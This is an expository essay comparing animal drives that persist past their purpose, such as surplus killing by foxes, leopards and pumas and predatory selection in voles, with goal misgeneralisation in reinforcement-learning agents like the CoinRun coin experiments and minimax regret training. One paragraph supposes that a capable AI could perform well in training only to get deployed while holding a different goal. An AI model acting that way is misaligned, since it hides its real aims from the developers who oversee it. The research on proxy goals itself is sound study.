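# Drives that outlive their purpose in animals and learned AI agents

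## What it means for a drive to outlive its purpose

*Killing behaviors in rodents* (d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which grasshopper mice killed 40 crickets in a row but ate only the first six or seven. These mice hunt insects for food, which is the obvious reason why a readiness to kill insects would have spread among their ancestors, yet they kept killing long after they had stopped eating.

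The same puzzle can arise wherever a process selects behaviour by its results, as natural selection and the training of artificial agents by reward both do. Both favour a behaviour for what it achieves, but they leave the nervous system or trained network with a tendency to perform the behaviour. As long as the behaviour produces the result, an observer cannot tell which of the two the animal or agent is after. When the behaviour stops producing the result, the tendency can persist. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, have collected such cases for decades. AI researchers have since produced comparable ones in trained agents, and some worry that a capable system might go on pursuing something that merely accompanied success in training. Whether the animal cases support that worry is a separate question, partly because researchers dispute how well evolution serves as a model of AI training.

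Here, a *drive* is a lasting tendency to seek or do something. Behaviour is the only evidence for it, and the word implies nothing about feelings. The *purpose* of a behaviour is shorthand for the effect that led selection or training to favour it, and does not imply that evolution has intentions. *Decoupling* is the loss of the link between a behaviour and that effect.

### Why the warbler left

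The zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers and considered them all correct. A mass of cold air had come through that day on a north wind. The shortening days had already made the bird ready to migrate. Its species had acquired a genetic constitution that makes it respond to such signals, unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, which stays put. And the warbler eats insects, so it would starve if it stayed in New Hampshire for the winter.

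Mayr called the cold air and the shortening days *proximate* causes, because they act on the bird's body at the time. He called the winter famine and the bird's genetic constitution *ultimate* causes, because they have a history that selection built into the species over thousands of generations.

Starvation is the ultimate reason warblers migrate, but proximate causes trigger this warbler's departure. If somebody stocked the garden with insects until spring, the ultimate reason for leaving would be gone, but both proximate causes on Mayr's list would remain. Drives can outlive their purposes because what triggers a behaviour is different from what made it worth having, and one can change without the other.

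Mayr also argued that an individual bird can act purposefully, because it carries an inherited program, but the historical process that produced the program cannot. Some programs specify their target. A young cowbird raised in the nest of a sparrow or warbler seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, though it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose, by contrast, inherits only a rule for acquiring a target, which is to accept as its parent the first moving object it can follow. The rule works because the first moving thing near a goose nest is usually a goose.

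Half a century later, *Cause and effect in biology revisited* found that Mayr's distinction was still widely accepted and had had both good and bad effects on the field. It is safe enough for keeping two questions apart. In 1963, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen made a finer division into four questions: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. The first two are proximate in Mayr's terms, and the last two are ultimate. In a 2024 paper on interpreting neural networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues suggest that the four questions may also be useful to AI practitioners.

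Development matters because even a plainly instinctive drive is partly learned in how an animal carries it out. In work that d'Isa and colleagues review, house mice that had never met a cricket took about 400 seconds on average to catch their first. By the eighth day of practice, they needed less than 40. The mice inherited the attack and became faster at it with experience.

### Selection building a drive

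Ultimate causes usually lie too far in the past for anyone to observe, but a breeding experiment in Kraków is an exception. It uses bank voles, small rodents that eat mostly leaves and seeds. Górska, Kotlík and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the laboratory*, put the animal share of the voles' diet at 1 to 16%, depending on the region. According to Jagiellonian University's 2015 account of the project, *How to turn a herbivore into a carnivore?*, biologists caught 320 wild voles in a Polish forest in 2000, bred them for three years and then began selective breeding.

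*Evolution of basal metabolic rate in bank voles from a multidirectional selection experiment* (Sadowska, Stawski and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. Each adult vole had ten minutes to catch a live cricket. A vole that caught it within 30 seconds got rank 1, slower voles got ranks 2 to 5, and a vole that caught nothing got rank 6. The team then bred from the faster voles, choosing mostly within families, and kept four separate selected lines and four unselected lines.

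d'Isa and colleagues report that about 20% of unselected voles attacked the cricket, compared with about 70% after 13 generations of selection. The selected voles had never encountered a cricket before the test. Attacks became more common in all four selected lines. The project's own figures show a larger difference. Sadowska and colleagues counted 75.3% attackers in the selected lines and 14.4% in the controls at generation 11, and Konczal, Koteja and colleagues (2017) give a fivefold difference at generation 13 in *Genomic response to selection for predatory behavior*. After more than 30 generations, almost every selected vole hunts successfully, according to a later project summary from NCN, Poland's National Science Centre.

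Having four independent selected lines matters more than having one very large line. In a small population, gene variants can become common by luck, which biologists call genetic drift. One line might come to attack crickets this way, but it is very unlikely that all four selected lines would while none of the four unselected lines did.

What the voles inherited is less clear. According to Jagiellonian University, well-fed voles at first took no interest in insects, and some had to go without food for up to twelve hours before they even looked at one. After several generations, most voles that had gone six hours without food attacked a cricket about 30 seconds after spotting it. Selection seems to have lowered the level of hunger needed for an attack. It may also have made the voles hungrier, since the genes that Konczal and colleagues found to differ most between selected and control lines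 include some associated with hunger, as well as others associated with aggression and the nervous system. The NCN summary lists as an open question whether selection raised only the propensity to attack or hunting skill as well. It also proposes swapping newborns between selected and unselected mothers to separate the effects of genes and upbringing. This test is needed because a vole that has never met a cricket cannot have learned about crickets but might still have been affected by its mother's behaviour.

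*Does the evolution of predatory behaviour alter stress response?* describes a sham hunt, in which voles went through the usual test conditions with no cricket. Afterwards, the selected voles had more of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood than the controls, an effect that came mainly from the females. The preprint interprets this as alertness and mobilisation. Because the result is a hormone level and not a behaviour, it is at most a hint about what happens when the prey is missing.

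The voles in this experiment had standard rodent food in their cages and did not need crickets to live. Quick catchers left more offspring because scientists used a ranking scheme to choose them as parents. Nothing in a vole represents that scheme. The offspring inherited a readiness to go for the cricket, and if the team stopped selecting, there is no reason to think that the voles already in the cages would hesitate over the next cricket.

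### Reward in place of selection

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) place an agent in a small maze that also contains an object, such as a red cross. At every turn, the agent receives a picture of the maze and moves up, down, left or right.

The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each possible move. The network's *weights*, a large set of numbers, determine which probabilities it outputs for each picture. The *reward* is the score. Reaching the object adds 1 and ends the episode, every other move subtracts 0.1, and the episode stops after 200 moves if the agent hasn't reached the object. An agent that reaches it in five moves scores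 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and one that never does scores −20.

An untrained agent blunders about. Training improves it by adjusting the weights after the fact, and in its simplest form the adjustment is

Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the weights, s for what the agent observed, a for the move it made, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gave to that move. The gradient term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which the weights would have to shift to make the move more likely next time. A, the *advantage*, measures how much better than expected things went afterwards, and α is a small step size. If A is positive the move becomes more probable in similar situations; if A is negative, less. Brown and Young used a refinement of this scheme that keeps each update small, and trained for three million steps per object.

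The reward enters this formula only through A, and the picture that the network receives does not include it. The reward affects the agent's behaviour only by changing the weights during training, much as the ranking scheme in Kraków affected the voles' attacks only by determining which voles bred. When training ends, developers commonly *freeze* the weights, so the same numbers produce every move from then on. Deleting or reversing the reward after that would not change the frozen policy.

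A mouse keeps learning all its life and may find out that a habit no longer brings a reward, but a network with frozen weights can adapt only as far as its current input or a built-in memory allows. Persistence is therefore less surprising in a frozen agent than in a mouse, and on its own it is weaker evidence of a drive. How the agent behaves when its surroundings change is more informative.

Such a change between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later is called *distribution shift*. Brown and Young created one by putting two objects in the maze, some with colours and shapes that no agent had met in training, and recording which object the agent reached first. The agents mostly didn't waver between the objects. When the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about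 90% of the pairs held back for checking. The agents had consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects even though training had never required them. Shape tended to affect their choices more than colour did.

### Goal misgeneralisation and reward misspecification

That last finding makes it easy to construct an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal after a distribution shift. Suppose the designers want an agent that fetches red things, and they train it in mazes where the only object is a red cross. It is rewarded only for fetching something red. Then they place it in a maze with a red ring and a black cross. If the agent has learned to seek crosses, it walks efficiently to the black one. Fetching crosses was a *proxy goal*, which differed from the rewarded outcome but always coincided with it in training,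 so training could not distinguish the two.

*Reward misspecification* is a fault in the score itself. Suppose a programmer leaves out the minus sign, so that each ordinary move adds 0.1 to the score instead of subtracting 0.1. The five-move route now scores 1.4, while wandering until time runs out scores 20, so training will produce an agent that wanders. The agent has learned what the score rewards, and the fault does not come from a change in its surroundings or from picking up on the wrong feature.

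Correcting the score fixes the wanderer, while the fetcher needs more varied mazes. The fetcher is like an animal whose drive has lost its purpose, because its behaviour no longer tracks what earned it reward. The wanderer's behaviour still tracks its reward, although its designers wanted something else. Misspecification has no strict counterpart in wild animals, because nobody set a target for evolution. It does have a counterpart in selective breeding. The Kraków team wanted predators but scored voles on how quickly they reached the cricket, and a vole that was merely hungrier would score well too.

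### Three conditions

A drive has outlived its purpose if the behaviour it produces developed because it had some effect, no longer has that effect, and continues even though it is now harmful or brings no benefit. Plenty of odd behaviour does not meet all three conditions.

The condition about shaping excludes by-products. Jagiellonian University reports that predatory voles are also more aggressive towards one another and their own young, though the later NCN summary still describes aggression within the species as something to be tested. If the report is right, this aggression is a by-product that nobody selected for, so it has no purpose of its own to outlive. The same is true of quirks that an agent had before training and that reward never strengthened. To meet the condition, a behaviour needs evidence about its history, such as a selection experiment, a comparison between related species,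 or a record of what training rewarded.

The link between a drive and its purpose can be weak, slow or unreliable and still exist. Hunting can feed an animal even if most hunts fail, and a carcass left today may be a meal next week. The Kraków voles, however eager, do not qualify as a case of decoupling as long as the scientists keep breeding from the quick ones. The wandering agent with the missing minus sign does not qualify either, because it collects its reward at every step. Decoupling can be brief, as when an animal is full, or permanent, as when the thing it fears has died out, and a claim about it should specify which.

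The hardest condition to establish is that the behaviour continues for no gain. A behaviour fails this condition if it stops after one or two useless repetitions, or if it has a benefit that nobody has noticed. If house mice become ten times faster over eight days of catching crickets, a kill that feeds nobody might still be useful practice for the next hunt. Shell removal by nesting birds may also have a benefit that is easy to miss. Many parents leave the nest to carry away the empty shell after a chick has hatched, which can look like fussiness. The New York Review of Books counts Tinbergen's investigation of this behaviour among his classics. Field experiments with gulls pointed to camouflage, because the white inside of a broken shell helps crows and other gulls find the brood.

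It is easier to check whether a drive still helps a trained agent than whether it still helps an animal, because the agent's reward is defined in code. In Brown and Young's mazes, a detour of ten moves lowers the agent's score by exactly 1.0. An animal's gain or loss has to be measured in survival and offspring, usually over a period longer than the study, and failing to find a benefit is weaker evidence that none exists than a computed score of zero.

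## How a proxy goal is learned and goes uncorrected

If every level of a video game has a coin at its exit, an agent that heads for exits makes the same moves and earns the same reward as one that heads for coins. As with the red cross in the maze, training therefore never shifts the exit-seeker's goal to coins.

This explains how a proxy goal survives training, but not why an agent would learn it instead of the real one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions for learning a proxy. The training situations must vary enough for the agent to acquire a general skill, because an agent trained in situations that are too similar tends to memorise a sequence of moves that is useless elsewhere. The proxy must also be correlated with the reward during training but not afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions,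 but an agent may still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on *inductive bias*, meaning the kinds of solution that a particular network and training method produce most readily.

Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour proxies for two reasons. First, a proxy can be easier to detect. An agent has to learn what coins look like to fetch one, but it hardly needs to look for a target to run right. Second, an agent can reach a proxy sooner. If reward comes only after several hundred moves, it is hard to work out which of them mattered, while a target reached every few moves gives the agent frequent guidance. They also cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who noted that agents with little experience or computing power often get more of the true reward when their training rewards a proxy instead.

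The delay is far longer in natural selection. Ainslie (2024) argues that an animal's behavioural goals therefore have to rest on patterns of reward. A meal's effect on an animal's number of descendants takes years to appear, but the animal tastes the meal immediately, so it can improve its diet within its lifetime by learning from taste.

Some AI safety researchers give another reason a proxy goal could go uncorrected, though it would apply only to much more capable systems. A system that understood its situation could do well in training for the sake of almost any long-term goal, because doing well would lead its developers to deploy it. Good performance would then be weak evidence about which goal the system had. The proxies in the experiments below do not depend on such understanding.

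### The coin that moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. The player's character starts at the far left, and a coin lies at the far right, behind fixed and moving obstacles. A level ends when the character collects the coin, dies by touching an obstacle, or reaches 1,000 time steps. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. A program can generate any number of different levels, but it always puts the coin at the far right. The game could therefore show whether an agent had learned to get past obstacles, but not whether it was pursuing the coin.

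Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin, worth 10 points, was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents from separate training runs did the same. These were the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation.

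An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it whenever it lies in the agent's path, so counting coins is a poor way to find out what goal the agent has learned. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. It got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this gap of 3.63 points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would. The agents may therefore be weakly attracted to the coin, but they probably collected most of the coins by accident.

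Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell whether such an agent is competent or just broken. They compare how probable its path through a grid would be if it were trying to reach a particular square with how probable the path would be if it were following an arbitrary rule for moving. If the first explanation makes the path more probable but the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small test, one agent walked to where the goal had been during training. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that this path came from a goal-seeker, the same as for an agent that found the goal wherever it was. For an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck, the probability was 0.0674. The calculation becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so the researchers judged the CoinRun agents by watching what they did.

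"Go to the exit" only roughly describes what the agents learned. The training method combines an *actor*, which is the policy, with a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from what is on the screen. Training judges a move by comparing its outcome with the critic's estimate. In a sample of 950 screens, the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was just in front of the wall, but all 114 times the character got there, the actor took it through the wall and kept moving right. The actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall that the critic valued, and neither had learned to value the coin.

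It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Colour therefore outweighed shape, but the opposite tended to happen in Brown and Young's mazes.

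Varied training can stop an agent from pursuing a proxy, and sometimes very little variety is enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. A maze task required more variety. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner during training later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

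### Regret and rare situations

Trainers who don't know which proxy to worry about cannot deliberately vary everything. A large and varied training set may contain rare situations in which the proxy and the real goal lead to different behavior. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyzed this case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

A level is *proxy-distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall short of the best possible score on the real goal by more than some amount C. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every perfect way of pursuing the proxy is also a perfect way of pursuing the real goal. A CoinRun level with the coin at the exit is non-distinguishing, and one with the coin on a ledge halfway along is usually distinguishing. The danger comes when distinguishing levels make up a tiny fraction α of the levels in training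 but a much larger fraction β of those the agent meets later.

The analysis depends on *regret*, which is a shortfall in score and has nothing to do with feelings. For a policy π in a level ℓ,

G(π; ℓ) = max V(π′; ℓ) − V(π; ℓ)

where V(π; ℓ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that level, with later rewards counting for less, and the maximum runs over all possible policies π′. A policy that does as well as anything could has a regret of zero.

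Standard training aims for the highest average score over the training levels. It almost never finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it ends with a policy whose average is within a tolerance ε of the best. They prove (Theorem 1) that if scores run from 0 to 1 and α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly after the shift and loses more than β × C there on average.

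For example, an agent might train on 1,000 levels, with the coin and the exit in different places in only one of them. The agent scores 1 for collecting the coin and 0 for missing it, with no penalty for delay. The tolerance is 0.01.

| Policy | Regret in the 999 ordinary levels | Regret in the separating level | Average loss | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
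| Exit-seeker | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

The exit-seeker's average loss is a tenth of the tolerance, so standard training could stop there. Ruling it out would take more than ten separating levels in the thousand. If all later levels are separating levels, its loss will be 1 on each. The theorem shows only that a proxy-seeker can stay within the tolerance. Whether training produces one depends on inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't cover.

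The right-hand column of the table suggests *minimax regret* training as a remedy. This training looks for the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest, as if an adversary examined the policy and then picked the levels. Against the exit-seeker, the adversary would pick only the separating level, and the loss would rise from 0.001 to 1, a hundred times the tolerance. It would find no level that causes the coin-seeker a loss.

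By Theorem 2, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum has an average regret of at most ε after the shift, whatever the new mixture of levels. In the basic version of the theory, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is perfect in every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret over any mixture of levels is also at most ε.

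An adversary that looked for low scores instead of high regret could fill training with levels that nobody can solve, where the coin-seeker and the exit-seeker both get 0. Regret in such a level is also zero, because the best possible score is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret gains no regret by picking it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the best worst-case score can leave the proxy in place when some levels offer little reward to anyone.

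Nobody has to know the proxy in advance for the paper's guarantee to hold, but trainers must be able to produce the distinguishing levels, and the reward in those levels must be correct. The paper acknowledges that, in practice, a reward function may be wrong in unusual cases.

### What the adversary managed in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of grid maze with a simulated mouse. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of a task in which agents collect more keys than they can use. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and for comparison also trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

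Under standard training, which drew levels at random, agents pursued the proxy in the corner and key mazes unless levels that distinguished it from the intended goal made up at least about 10% of training. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

The adversary was an algorithm that kept a store of levels, estimated the agent's regret in each and replayed those where it was highest. A more flexible version also edited stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner maze, all versions taught the mouse to go for the cheese even when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the flexible version was given the exact best score for every level, it succeeded in all three kinds of maze at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even 1 in 100,000.

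When there were no distinguishing levels, the replaying algorithm had none to replay. The flexible version could still prevent misgeneralisation, but only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

A harder problem is that regret depends on the best possible score, which is usually unknown. In a more realistic set-up, the algorithm instead used the agent's highest score so far in the level. This failed in the key maze. Chests were scarce in its distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely got a high score by chance. Its best and latest scores were then both poor, so its estimated regret was low even though it had room to improve. With this estimate, the flexible adversary did worse than random selection of levels.

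### Rat tails, dopamine and moved coins

Proxies also cause trouble outside computers. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that a single mechanism causes many of these cases. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government paid residents one cent per rat tail to reduce the number of rats. Soon live rats without tails were running through the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty.

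In the article's terms, a *regulator* with a goal rewards or selects *agents* by some *proxy* for that goal. It usually needs a proxy because it cannot observe the goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action. Pressure towards *proxy failure* arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and can be produced in ways that do not serve the goal, even if no agent cheats on purpose. John and colleagues cite a report of 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. The competition favours fast newborns, and speed may be a fair test of health, but it also favours newborns that put their growth into strong forearms at the expense of everything else.

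The Hanoi scheme was a case of reward misspecification because it paid people for the wrong thing. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent still learned a proxy goal. The article's account of addiction is closer to CoinRun. John and colleagues treat dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, as one of the brain's proxies for value. It helps an animal learn what is worth doing, and addictive drugs act on it directly, without the benefits that normally go with it. Each animal learns from a signal that usually accompanied survival and reproduction, which are what natural selection acted on.

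In their response to commentators, John and colleagues distinguish *closed* proxy failure, where pursuing the proxy ruins it, from *open* proxy failure, where the proxy is a poor guide for some outside reason. Breeding rats for their tails is closed failure. The moved coin is open failure, because researchers moved it and the agent's habit of running right didn't cause the move. CoinRun therefore doesn't support the article's central claim that optimising a proxy drives it away from the goal. It does support the article's argument that a proxy can reflect only a limited set of past environments (those an animal's ancestors lived in or an AI system trained in), while the environments that may come later are unlimited.

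John and colleagues also describe what limits proxy failure. If the regulator is itself subject to selection, a proxy that diverges too far from the goal causes the regulator to fail. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong things can go bankrupt, and a peacock whose tail grows too large will not survive. This check corrects populations by removing the failures, so it doesn't help the individual peacock. For trained agents, the equivalent would be developers who notice the failure and discard or retrain the agent.

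### Many drives in one animal

Individual animals may have their own defence against proxy failure because they pursue many proxies at once, as Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary on the article. The hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, has separate circuits for goals such as feeding, drinking and mating, and other circuits learn more flexible goals that serve these. The goals often conflict, and the commentary compares the striatum, another deep region, to a parliament that arbitrates between them. Each goal is an imperfect stand-in for evolutionary fitness, but a balance of them approximates fitness better than any one pursued to excess. On this view, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on a single goal.

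The argument is plausible but limited. A thirsty animal will usually stop what it is doing to drink, which limits the time and effort any one drive can take up. But balancing drives does not make any of them more accurate, so an animal could still spend some time and effort on something pointless. The commentary draws on existing findings about the brain and does not test whether animals with fewer competing drives suffer more from proxy failure.

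Rewarding an agent for several things at once is only an apparent counterpart in training, because the usual method adds the rewards into a single score before it changes any weights. Extra terms would help only if one of them separated the proxy from the real goal in levels the agent plays. CoinRun's reward was already correct, and adding to it would not have made the training levels more informative.

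An agent with several proxies can still go wrong. In the CoinRun system, the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, and the agent still missed the coin. The critic does not affect the agent's moves after training, and both proxies depended on the coin being at the right-hand end. Hunger and thirst can check each other because they respond to different things. If two proxies each mislead an agent in one situation out of 100, and do so independently, both will mislead it in only one out of 10,000. The second proxy adds no protection if both depend on the same cue, because they will fail in the same situations.

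Kurth-Nelson and colleagues extend their argument to groups of artificial agents. In a population that plays rock-paper-scissors and has settled on rock, a mutant that always plays paper will take over, then one that plays scissors, and the cycle will repeat without overall improvement. A varied population, by contrast, forces its members to find better solutions. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues therefore recommend AI systems with different objectives and ways of operating. Training more agents would not by itself supply that variety. Langosco and colleagues trained agents separately on the same levels, and the agents consistently ended up running past the coin.

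Hunger and thirst interrupt an animal's other activities throughout its life. The closest match to this defence is the adversary in minimax regret training, a separate process with an opposing aim that interrupts the pursuit of a proxy goal by producing situations in which that pursuit fails. But the adversary works only during training, so if the developers then freeze the weights, any proxy goal it has missed stays in them.

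## Killing without eating, and collecting without use

A *stop rule* is whatever ends a behaviour once it has met the need it serves. Thirst may interrupt a hunt, but it isn't a stop rule for hunting, because it can do so whether or not the hunt is still useful. Fullness is the obvious stop rule for eating, but it need not stop an animal from killing, which is a separate act that comes before eating.

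Predators sometimes stop killing because their surroundings offer nothing more to chase. Wildlife Online's *Do foxes kill for fun?*, a page on a naturalist's website, gives the example of lions hunting zebra. By the time the lions have caught one, the others have fled and nothing nearby can set off another chase. Someone who watched lions only on open plains couldn't tell whether they stopped because they had enough or because no zebra were left within reach. Finding out requires observing predators with prey that can't escape.

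### Gulls, gazelles and penguins

The zoologist Hans Kruuk defined *surplus killing* in 1972, and Stuart (1986) quotes his definition in *The incidence of surplus killing by Panthera pardus and Felis caracal*. A predator kills an animal of a species it would usually eat, but neither the predator, its offspring nor any other member of its social group eats from the carcass, although they have free access to it. If a farmer scares a leopard off a dead sheep, the kill doesn't count, because the leopard has lost access. Strictly, a kill also doesn't count if the predator or its group eats even a mouthful. The definition sets no time limit, so a carcass that looks like surplus at dawn may no longer count if they eat from it two nights later.

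Kruuk's fox cases come from a colony of black-headed gulls at Ravenglass in Cumbria in the early 1960s. According to Wildlife Online, foxes killed and abandoned nearly 1,500 adult gulls there in three years, as well as many more chicks. They buried many of the eggs they took, but typically fewer than 5% of the gulls. The killing happened on very dark or stormy nights, when the gulls stayed so still that Kruuk and his co-workers could walk up and lift them off their nests. In the Serengeti, Kruuk recorded spotted hyenas killing more than 80 Thomson's gazelles in one dark night and leaving most of them uneaten.

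Kruuk inferred from such cases that fullness probably stops a carnivore from searching for prey, but not from catching and killing prey already within reach. On an ordinary night this limits the killing, since a full fox doesn't go looking for gulls and they don't come to it. But when the birds in a colony won't move, a full fox can keep killing without having to search.

Fences, like dark nights, can lead predators to kill more than they eat. Stuart collected 104 incidents in which leopards had killed farm animals in South Africa's Cape Province. In 76 of them a leopard killed at least two animals, and in the worst it killed 51 sheep and lambs. Caracals, which are smaller cats, killed more than one animal in only 17 of 79 incidents. Most of the surplus killing by both species took place in holding pens or against fence lines. In 44 cases the leopard dragged one animal away, ate part of it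 and left the others. One leopard hauled an adult sheep more than three kilometres. An animal that goes to such trouble over one carcass evidently wants food, but its interest in carrying and eating ended after one sheep, while its killing had continued past the first.

A popular explanation for henhouse massacres is that trapped hens keep flapping in panic, which provokes the fox to keep killing until none are left alive. Wildlife Online supports this explanation and mentions foxes that took a single bird because the others stayed calm on their shelves. But it also notes that the gulls at Ravenglass don't fit, since they sat quietly while foxes killed their neighbours. Tinbergen suggested more simply that a fox may need "an unquenchable urge to kill on sight" to succeed at all.

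A more recent case comes from the coast of Argentine Patagonia, where Magellanic penguins nest on small islets in Islote Lobos National Park. Twice a day, low tide joins the islets to the mainland for three or four hours, so a puma can walk across. In *Surplus Killing of Magellanic Penguins (Spheniscus magellanicus) by Puma (Puma concolor)*, Hombre, Arias and colleagues (2026) report at least 961 dead penguins from the 2025–26 breeding season. Of these, 887 were adults, equal to 3.52% of the local breeding population. On 18 October, visitors to one islet saw no dead birds. Two days later, about 185 adults lay dead among the nests with deep bites to the neck. Some were missing their heads, but the bodies were otherwise whole. Across the season, the carcasses showed little or no sign of feeding.

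Nobody knows what triggered the killing. Low tide had opened the same route in earlier seasons, and in 2024–25 the researchers found only four dead adults with such wounds. They have no data on whether other prey had become scarce or pumas more common. In January, rangers saw an adult puma resting among the nests, badly emaciated and with an exposed fracture in its left hind leg, and in February they saw it leaving another islet. If this animal did much of the killing, it left hundreds of penguins almost untouched while it was starving, so fullness can't explain why it didn't eat them. But Hombre and colleagues think that more than one puma may have taken part, and the rangers describe the injured one walking and resting, not killing. Stuart mentions a similar case on a South African farm, where mass killings of hens, two within a few days, stopped after someone trapped a young male leopard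 in poor condition. Weak predators may go where prey is easiest to catch, which would explain why these animals were there but not why they left so much meat.

### Crickets, rats and full stomachs

People who find carcasses rarely know how hungry the predator was. Laboratory tests can control both the predator's hunger and how the prey appears.

The grasshopper mice that killed 40 crickets and ate six or seven met them one at a time, so a panicking crowd did not drive the killing. When the mice met 25 crickets at once, they killed all of those too, d'Isa and colleagues report. Omnivorous rodents do not kill a surplus like this, although many kill readily. In one comparison, 80.8% of black-striped mice killed the cockroach in front of them. A readiness to kill insects can therefore exist with or without a stop rule. The number of kills alone does not show whether a rodent has one, because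 some rodents eat a great deal. A 20-gram black-eared mouse can eat up to 40 monarch butterflies in a night.

Grasshopper mice are only one group of carnivorous rodents, and they may differ from their omnivorous relatives in ways other than diet. Still, the contrast makes it hard to argue that evolution cannot produce a stop rule for killing in a small mammal.

Adamec (1976), in *The interaction of hunger and preying in the domestic cat*, kept six cats without food for 48 hours and then offered them pairs of foods to rank their preferences. The foods were beef, fish and chicken cat food, salmon, and freshly killed rat, either warm or cooled. On separate days, the hungry cats then got one of these foods, starting with the least preferred, and a live rat appeared after they had been eating for 45 seconds. The cats stopped eating, travelled four feet, leaped off a shelf and killed the rat, then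 carried it back to the dish and continued their meal. A cat failed to attack only once, while eating its favourite food.

In most cases the cats preferred the food in the dish to rat, yet they left it to attack the rat. They attacked as quickly, and bit and killed in the same way, as when there was no food. For these cats, killing a rat was evidently not just the first step in eating it.

However, all the cats were hungry and less than a minute into their first meal in two days. The experiment shows that killing takes priority over eating, but not whether killing continues once the cats are no longer hungry.

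Biben's 1979 study of domestic cats varied both hunger and prey size. *Domestic cat predatory behaviour linked to hunger, prey size and personality*, an article on the hobby website Pictures of Cats, reports that cats were more likely to kill if they were hungry and if the prey was small, but they did not have to be hungry to kill. When the two factors conflicted, as when a full cat met small prey, cats tended to play with the prey "before, after or instead of killing". The veterinary encyclopaedia WikiVet adds that hungry cats killed faster and took on larger, more dangerous prey, but hunger did not appear to change how much they hunted.

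According to a text from the University of Bristol's veterinary school on VIN, a veterinary information service, African wildcats keep hunting even after they have killed and eaten because they hunt alone for scattered prey and often fail. A full stomach reduces their motivation less than it does in canids, the family of dogs, wolves and foxes. This conflicts with Kruuk's suggestion that fullness stops the search for prey, if it is meant to cover every carnivore.

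Feral cats in Australia don't seem to leave the largest heaps of carcasses, although one might expect them to if the text is right. *Surplus killing by introduced predators in Australia* (Short, Kinnear and Robley, 2002) collects cases involving foxes and dingoes, both canids, but none involving feral cats. Cats that hunt scattered mice probably seldom come across dozens of animals that can't get away, and surplus killing requires such prey as well as a predator that doesn't stop.

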